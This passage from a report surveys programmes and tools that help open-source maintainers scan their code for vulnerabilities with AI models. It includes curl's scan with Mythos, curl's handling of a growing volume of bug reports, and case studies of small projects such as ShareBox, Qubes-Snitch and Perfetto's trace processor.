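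CodeMender is also available as a separate tool that searches for flaws in C, C++, Python, JavaScript, Rust and several other languages. It needs a Google Cloud project and charges for the tokens it uses. It was in preview in July, according to TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026). For a one-person project, a coding agent the maintainer already uses is probably simpler to set up.

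Alpha-Omega funds security work on projects of every size, including small but essential components that individuals maintain. In March, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced that Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF would manage $12.5 million in grants from AI and technology companies. This help comes as grants, shared services and advice, and there is no standard package for every applicant.

Alpha-Omega also provided the initial funding for Akrites, a joint effort to coordinate security fixes. The Linux Foundation (2026) launched it in June with backing from companies including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Akrites has a shared response team that works with maintainers, so that they don't get reports of the same flaw from several companies. If a critical package has no active maintainer, Akrites will act as "maintainer of last resort" and fix the latest version.

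Other money reaches small projects only indirectly. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced $35 million in credits for organisations that help secure open-source software, starting with a few large grants. It also announced that customers could scan code with Mythos 5 through Claude Security, but only on Enterprise plans. Anthropic's opt-in scanning service for open-source projects suits small projects better, though it is limited by how many findings people can check.

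### Open-weight models

Maintainers can use an open-weight model without applying for access, and nobody can withdraw a copy they have downloaded. GLM 5.3, one such model, has found flaws in well-defended software. Maintainers can run an open-weight model in three ways.

The easiest option is to pay a company that hosts the model and charges by the token. The maintainer needs no special hardware, but the host can set its own rules and may see flaws the project hasn't fixed yet. A hosted model is a good fallback when another vendor's safeguards block legitimate work.

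A project can also rent a machine by the hour, which gives more control but is expensive if the machine sits idle. Suppose a suitable machine costs $20 an hour and fifty runs through a hosting company cost $40. Renting would be cheaper only if the machine finished all fifty runs in under two hours.

Running a model locally keeps everything private, but memory limits which models will fit. A compressed model often uses four bits, or half a byte, for each parameter, so one with 30 billion parameters needs about 15 GB, which fits on some consumer graphics cards. One with 400 billion needs about 200 GB, far more than an ordinary desktop has. Both need additional memory for the text they process. A small local model is therefore better suited to a quick first pass over every function than to a long search.

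### The routes compared

| Route | Who can use it | What it provides | Duration and latest status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paid models | Subscribers and API customers | Code review and patching, with safeguards | While paying |
| Anthropic's Defense Access | Verified individuals and organisations | Mythos 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 with fewer blocks | Open; Anthropic can withdraw access |
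| Daybreak Blue | Verified adults and organisations | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol and some earlier models | Open; approval required |
| Claude for Open Source | Maintainers and contributors who meet a threshold or make a case | Claude Ultra | Six months; open, up to 10,000 people |
| Codex for Open Source | Core maintainers of widely used or important projects | ChatGPT Pro, with credits and hosted scanning for some | Six months; open in August |
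| Codex Security plugin and command-line tool | Developers scanning code they own | Scans and suggested patches | Available; model use costs extra |
| Daybreak access credits | Maintainers with limited resources, US first | Subsidised models and support | OpenAI aims to use the fund by about March 2027 |
| Patch the Planet | Selected projects | A week of an engineer's time, patches and ChatGPT Pro | Open to applications |
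| OSS-Fuzz with CodeMender | Enrolled C and C++ projects | Free fuzzing and proposed patches | Continuous; patches in beta in July |
| CodeMender | Google Cloud customers | Scans, checks and patches | Paid; in preview in July |
| Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF | Projects they choose to support | Grants, shared services and advice | Varies |
| Akrites | Critical open-source projects | Coordinated fixes, and maintenance if nobody else is active | Launched in June |
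| Open-weight models | Anyone with hardware or a host | A model without an approval process | Permanent once downloaded |

### A popular library with one maintainer

Suppose one person maintains a Python library with three million downloads a month. They easily pass the threshold for Claude for Open Source and have a strong case for Codex for Open Source. They could start with Claude Ultra, apply for Defense Access if the safeguards block their scans, and save ChatGPT Pro for a later scan with a different model. Applying to Patch the Planet would also be worthwhile, because they will run out of time before they use up the free allowance. At one bug every two weeks, they could fix only 13 during a six-month subscription.

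A C library could be just as important but look much less widely used, because people often get C libraries through a Linux distribution or copy the source into their own program, and a package registry counts neither. The maintainer may need to rely on the criticality score or explain the library's importance in the application. If OSS-Fuzz accepts the library, the maintainer will also get free patches for the memory errors OSS-Fuzz finds.

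### A niche tool with 200 users

A tool for cataloguing telescope images might have 200 users and no other software that depends on it. It would meet none of the project thresholds for Claude for Open Source, and the discretionary route is for software with many dependents. The maintainer could still qualify through other work, such as a hundred merged contributions to larger projects.

Neither Defense Access nor Daybreak Blue has a popularity requirement, so this maintainer can apply for the same access as the popular library's maintainer, but has to pay for it. An ordinary subscription and a few scans of the code that opens image files would be a sensible start. If the tool only reads files its users made themselves, even that may not be urgent.

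### A dormant package

Suppose 4,000 repositories depend on a small package that nobody has updated for three years. Its maintainer can qualify for Claude for Open Source if they still work on other open-source projects, because the 90-day rule applies to the person, not the package. A maintainer who has stopped programming can't qualify, even with 4,000 dependents.

Akrites is meant for this situation, provided it considers the package critical. But a contributor to an August discussion on Openwall stressed that the promise of last-resort maintenance applies only when there is no active maintainer. A maintainer who answers email twice a year but never makes a release might count as active, which would leave the package without fixes. Developers who depend on it could offer to become maintainers or repair their own copy. Anyone using the original would remain exposed until they switched.

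### Who is left out

Most projects that are useful but not widely used don't qualify for the free programmes, and neither do some maintainers of important software. Claude for Open Source excludes anyone under 18 and people in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. It also excludes developers who have avoided GitHub, however much code they have published elsewhere.

Anthropic's identity check for Mythos 5.2 also excludes some developers. Many open-source developers work under pseudonyms, and some have good reasons not to give an AI company their passport. They can still use the standard models or an open-weight one.

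Maintainers who have access but no time are harder to help. Most of these programmes offer models or credits, but a maintainer who already has thirty unfixed bugs needs someone to review patches and make releases. Patch the Planet provides some of that help for a week. Akrites may take over if the maintainer disappears, but a maintainer who stays and falls behind has fewer sources of help.

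## What happened when curl and smaller projects tried it

Alpha-Omega offered Mythos Preview to open-source projects including curl, a program and library for transferring data that runs in phones, cars, televisions and servers. curl has about 176,000 lines of C, far fewer than Firefox but far more than most small projects. Stenberg (2026) names seven people on its security team, including Daniel Stenberg himself, who founded curl almost thirty years ago and works on it full time. He writes about curl's security, including what went badly, on his blog, daniel.haxx.se.

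### One scan with Mythos

AI tools had already searched curl's code several times. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, a May blog post, Stenberg wrote that AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI's Codex Security had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in the previous eight to ten months. Probably a dozen or more of those bugs were vulnerabilities that received CVEs.

Stenberg signed a contract for access to Mythos, waited for weeks, and then heard that there was a hiccup. Eventually someone who already had access offered to run the scan instead. Stenberg accepted, since he wouldn't have had much time to experiment with prompts anyway. The report arrived on 6 May. It covered 178,000 lines and listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, which curl's security team spent a number of hours checking:

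- One was a real vulnerability of low severity.
- Three were false positives, because curl's documentation already described the shortcomings.
- One was an ordinary bug.

The report also described about twenty bugs that weren't vulnerabilities, with hardly any false positives among them. It listed no memory-safety flaws. When commenters on daniel.haxx.se asked about the cost, Stenberg replied that the tokens were a gift and that he hadn't asked.

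The scan didn't follow Mozilla's method. According to a note in the report, several agents read files in parallel, and the main session then reread the source to check each suspected flaw. The note doesn't mention running test cases, so the scan was more like a careful code review than a search for inputs that crash the program. A verifier told to reject anything the documentation already warns about might have caught the three false positives.

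### Two readings of the result

Stenberg concluded that the hype around Mythos was "primarily marketing". He saw no evidence that Mythos found more problems, or more advanced ones, than the earlier tools. But he wrote that AI tools are significantly better than traditional code analysers, and that any project that hasn't used them will probably find a huge number of flaws once it does.

SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds Only One Curl Vulnerability* describes reactions to the result. Some people said it reflected well on curl, because people and other AI tools had already tested it so heavily that little remained to find. Others agreed with Stenberg. One commenter thought it highly unlikely that Mythos had found curl's last vulnerability. Erik Cabetas of Include Security had heard of similar results from several organisations with access to Mythos, though the article doesn't name them.

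The commenter was right. curl had published 188 CVEs when Stenberg wrote his post. *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the total had reached 215 two releases later, and that the October release added 22 more. The Mythos scan had found one of these 49 new CVEs, which were published over about five months. Some of the others may be in newer code, but it is unlikely that most are.

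One of the 49 was a use-after-free, and the scan had reported no memory errors of that kind. AISLE's *CVE-2026-10536* lists curl 8.20.0, the latest release at the time of the scan, as affected. The flaw is easy to overlook when reading the code because it needs an option that hardly anyone uses. But curl's *HTTP/2 stream-dependency tree UAF* (2026) notes that AddressSanitizer reports an error when a program triggers the flaw, so an agent that had written a test case for that option could have confirmed it.

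Heavy testing doesn't fully explain the short list either. *Revelio* describes an AI system that researchers ran on nine randomly chosen OSS-Fuzz projects, all heavily fuzzed. The runs took about an hour per project and cost $300 in total. The researchers confirmed 14 security issues by hand, including two that had been there for almost ten years. That is an average of about one and a half per project, so finding one vulnerability in a single pass over curl is not unusual, especially after three other AI tools had removed the easier bugs.

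This supports Stenberg's view that a maintainer can get good results without Mythos. Mythos may still have been better than the other tools, which had the advantage of searching curl earlier and for much longer. A reader suggested running Mythos on an older version of the code for a fairer comparison, but Stenberg left that to others because he mostly cared about improving curl.

Both readings broadly support starting with an ordinary model if a project has never had an AI scan. If Stenberg is right, a maintainer loses little by doing so. The critics' argument implies that curl's single vulnerability is a poor guide to less-tested code, which should contain more. The two readings differ mainly on whether to apply for Mythos afterwards. A commenter who had used AI tools on HAProxy, a program that spreads web traffic across servers, suggested running smaller models first and perhaps trying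 a bigger one once they return only false positives and trivial findings.

### Reports from outside

Most of curl's work with AI findings comes from strangers' reports. From 2019 until 31 January this year, curl ran a bug bounty, which pays people for reporting vulnerabilities. It ended the bounty because worthless AI-written reports had become too great a burden. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), Stenberg described the decision as an attempt to reduce "terror reporting".

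At the same time, curl moved its security reports from the reporting platform HackerOne to GitHub. Stenberg (2026), in *curl security moves again*, called the move a mistake. curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March but still offered no rewards.

The reports then became much better. According to daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), a summary of one of Stenberg's posts, about 15–16% turned out to be vulnerabilities, while the number of reports had doubled again. Ending the bounty may have helped, but better models were probably the main cause. A Mastodon poll found the same trend in dozens of other projects, including the Linux kernel and Django. ISRG (2026), the nonprofit behind the Let's Encrypt certificate service, also says that reports in general went from mostly worthless in 2025 to mostly useful in 2026, though it warns that they often get the severity wrong.

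Even at 15%, most reports don't describe a vulnerability. In the 11 April 2026 issue of his email newsletter, *Daniel's week*, Stenberg counted seven new reports, one of which was accurate. Many of the other recent reports described ordinary bugs or unclear documentation. In the 18 April issue, he wrote that he had confirmed a seventh vulnerability for the next release that week, then decided it was just a bug.

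By late May, curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the rate in 2024. At a 15% confirmation rate, that is about one vulnerability a week, plus six other reports to read and answer. For each real flaw, someone has to write a patch, find when the bug entered the code, and publish an advisory. In *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), Stenberg wrote that he was spending almost all his days on this work, and that his wife had for the first time voiced concern about his hours. He also expected curl to publish at least 60 CVEs in 2026, up from his April forecast of about 50.

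curl's maintainers then stopped accepting vulnerability reports for the whole of July. They reviewed features they had been neglecting, took holidays and, according to Stenberg, felt relief within days. No emergency came up. Several other projects did the same. This is easy for a small project to copy, since it takes only a notice on the page where people report flaws. It is riskier for a project whose flaws tend to be serious. All the vulnerabilities curl had confirmed in the previous few years were of low or medium severity.

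curl brought its October release forward by a few weeks to fix a high-severity flaw, the project's first since 2023. The release also fixed 21 less serious vulnerabilities. Stenberg withheld details of the serious flaw until the release, but planned to give advance warning to paying support customers and a mailing list for operating-system distributors.

### Small projects that scanned their own code

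ShareBox is a media server written in PHP, with about 22,000 lines of code and one developer. *I Audited My Own Open-Source Project With 26 AI Agents* describes how the developer divided the work. Eleven agents each read part of the code, and two more summarised its structure and tests. Twelve then each scored one quality, such as security or performance, and a final agent challenged any scores that seemed too generous. The developer doesn't name the model or give the hours spent, the cost or the number of false positives.

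The main finding was in the script that starts ShareBox in a container. The script copies settings into a PHP file and, according to a comment in it, cleans them first so that nobody can insert code. But it cleaned only text settings. Three settings that should have held a number or a true/false value went in unchecked, so anyone who could change one could run their own code on the server. The flaw was real but less alarming than it sounds, because a person who can change a container's settings usually controls the container already. Another finding, which may have mattered more, was that anyone with a public link could use functions that managed the film posters.

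The developer checked the main flaw in the source, made seven fixes and tested each in a real container. A second round of agents then found that one fix had introduced a bug that left the web server no longer able to write to its database after the container restarted. The agents also found that many of ShareBox's hundreds of tests only checked whether certain text appeared in the source, so they would pass even if the function didn't work. The developer replaced the most important of these with tests that run the code.

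*I ran a security audit on my own Python codebase* describes a much smaller scan, in which SystAgProject gave 124 Python files to Claude Opus 4.7 in four batches. The scan took 22 seconds and cost $0.90. The model reported one high-severity and two medium-severity findings. One was a real bug, which the developer fixed within the hour, and the other two were risks the developer hadn't considered. A scan this fast can only read the code, so it is closer to Mozilla's earlier GPT-4 trials than to the harness Mozilla built later. But at less than a cent per file, it is a reasonable first pass if the maintainer is willing to check a handful of findings by hand.

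The maintainer of Qubes-Snitch, a hobby firewall for the Qubes operating system, got a second model's opinion without paying for it. In the forum thread *Please let your fancy AIs scan my Qubes-Snitch code to find bugs*, the maintainer, who was already using ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, asked others to try different models. The suggested prompt included an instruction to trust rules the user had edited by hand, which excludes a group of false positives in advance. A volunteer ran Claude Opus 4.8 for 25 minutes, then had the same model check its findings against the source. A different model would have been a better checker because it is less likely to repeat the first one's mistakes. The firewall wasn't ready for use yet, so the maintainer could fix flaws in public without exposing anyone.

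Open-weight models can do this kind of work on a maintainer's own machine. Pedal Assist Coding, a site about programming with AI, describes using a local copy of Qwen 3.6 to examine a project called Knosh, then running a second test with Mistral. Its author expects scanning every file with a hosted model to be rather expensive, and thinks local models can still contribute.

Larger projects not written in C or C++ now scan their code routinely. Discourse, which makes open-source forum software, runs multi-day scans with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus in every release cycle, according to daily.dev. Its agents must confirm each finding with a failing test before a person sees it.

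### Projects that someone else scanned

The best evidence for Stenberg's prediction about unscanned code comes from trace processor, a C++ library in Perfetto that analyses recordings of how software ran. Its maintainer works on it full-time. Nobody had spent much time looking for security flaws in it by hand, although Google's fuzzers had run on it and by then rarely found anything.

In April a central team at Google began sending the maintainer findings from AI scans. *17 bugs in 10 weeks from AI security scanning* counts 21 reports, of which 17 were real and four weren't worth acting on. Ten of the real bugs were missing bounds checks and five were use-after-frees. The maintainer has fixed all 17. For the simpler ones, a coding agent wrote a fix of 10 to 20 lines in about ten minutes, and the maintainer reviewed every line. One use-after-free required a redesign the maintainer had been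 putting off for almost a year.

The maintainer found the pace manageable, but credited three advantages that many projects lack: the work is part of a paid job, someone else runs the scans, and someone seems to filter out the obvious mistakes first. About four in five reports described a real problem worth fixing, a rate that would be much harder to reach with an unfiltered scan.

Rust projects have a particularly good filter for findings in Miri, a tool that runs Rust code and reports when it breaks the language's memory rules. *The unreasonable effectiveness of LLMs for auditing Rust code* (Davidoff, 2026) describes scans of widely used Rust packages with GPT-5.5, using only Codex and a prompt. A scan succeeded if it produced a small test that failed in Miri. Davidoff reported dozens of issues this way. The most serious was in jxl-oxide, an image decoder that Davidoff had already fuzzed.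 The fuzzer had missed the bug because it occurred only on 32-bit systems with very large images.

Davidoff also scanned jxl-rs, a decoder for the same image format that Firefox and Chromium are adopting, and found nothing. Many careful small projects should expect a similar result, which is good news for their users.

### Why the successes are easier to find

Maintainers who find nothing have little reason to write about it, and those who find an embarrassing flaw may prefer to fix it quietly. Some who do write have a product to promote. The developer who spent $0.90 was testing a scanner that produces $49 security reports, and AISLE sells the system that found several of curl's flaws. Curl's disappointing scan became widely known largely because Stenberg writes openly and Mythos was already in the news.

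Maintainers can't work out from a collection of blog posts how likely a scan is to find a serious flaw, because those who find one may be more likely to write about it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 200 maintainers scan their code and ten find a serious flaw. If five of those ten write about their scans, but only about four of the other 190 do, readers might conclude that more than half of scans find a serious flaw, when the true figure is 5%.

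### What Mozilla already had

| | Firefox | curl | ShareBox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | Mozilla's own system | Years of fuzzing, including OSS-Fuzz | None mentioned |
| Builds and tests | At least one AddressSanitizer build a day | Strict compiler settings, code analysers and AI review of changes | Hundreds of tests, many of which didn't run the code |
| Security staff | A dedicated team | A team of seven | None |
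| Releases | A release team, with weekly updates since the autumn | Usually weeks apart, sooner for a serious flaw | One developer |

Mozilla's agents could check their work with its fuzzing tools. Curl has good tools for this too, but the Mythos scan apparently didn't use them, and three of its five main findings were false positives. ShareBox's developer had to write proper tests to be sure that a fix hadn't broken anything.

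Experience also makes checking faster. Mozilla had "many years of experience picking apart the work" of the world's best security researchers (quoted in LWN, 2026). Curl's team has also judged vulnerability reports for many years, and still needed hours to check five claims. A maintainer who has never handled a security report will probably take longer, and may have nobody to ask whether a finding is a vulnerability or an ordinary bug.

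ISRG notes that Google's Chrome has had significantly more resources for finding and fixing vulnerabilities than Firefox, and expects AI to narrow such gaps between projects. That seems right for finding bugs, since a lone PHP developer can now have 26 agents read every line. The gap in fixing them is harder to close, because ShareBox's developer still had to check, write and deploy all seven fixes alone.
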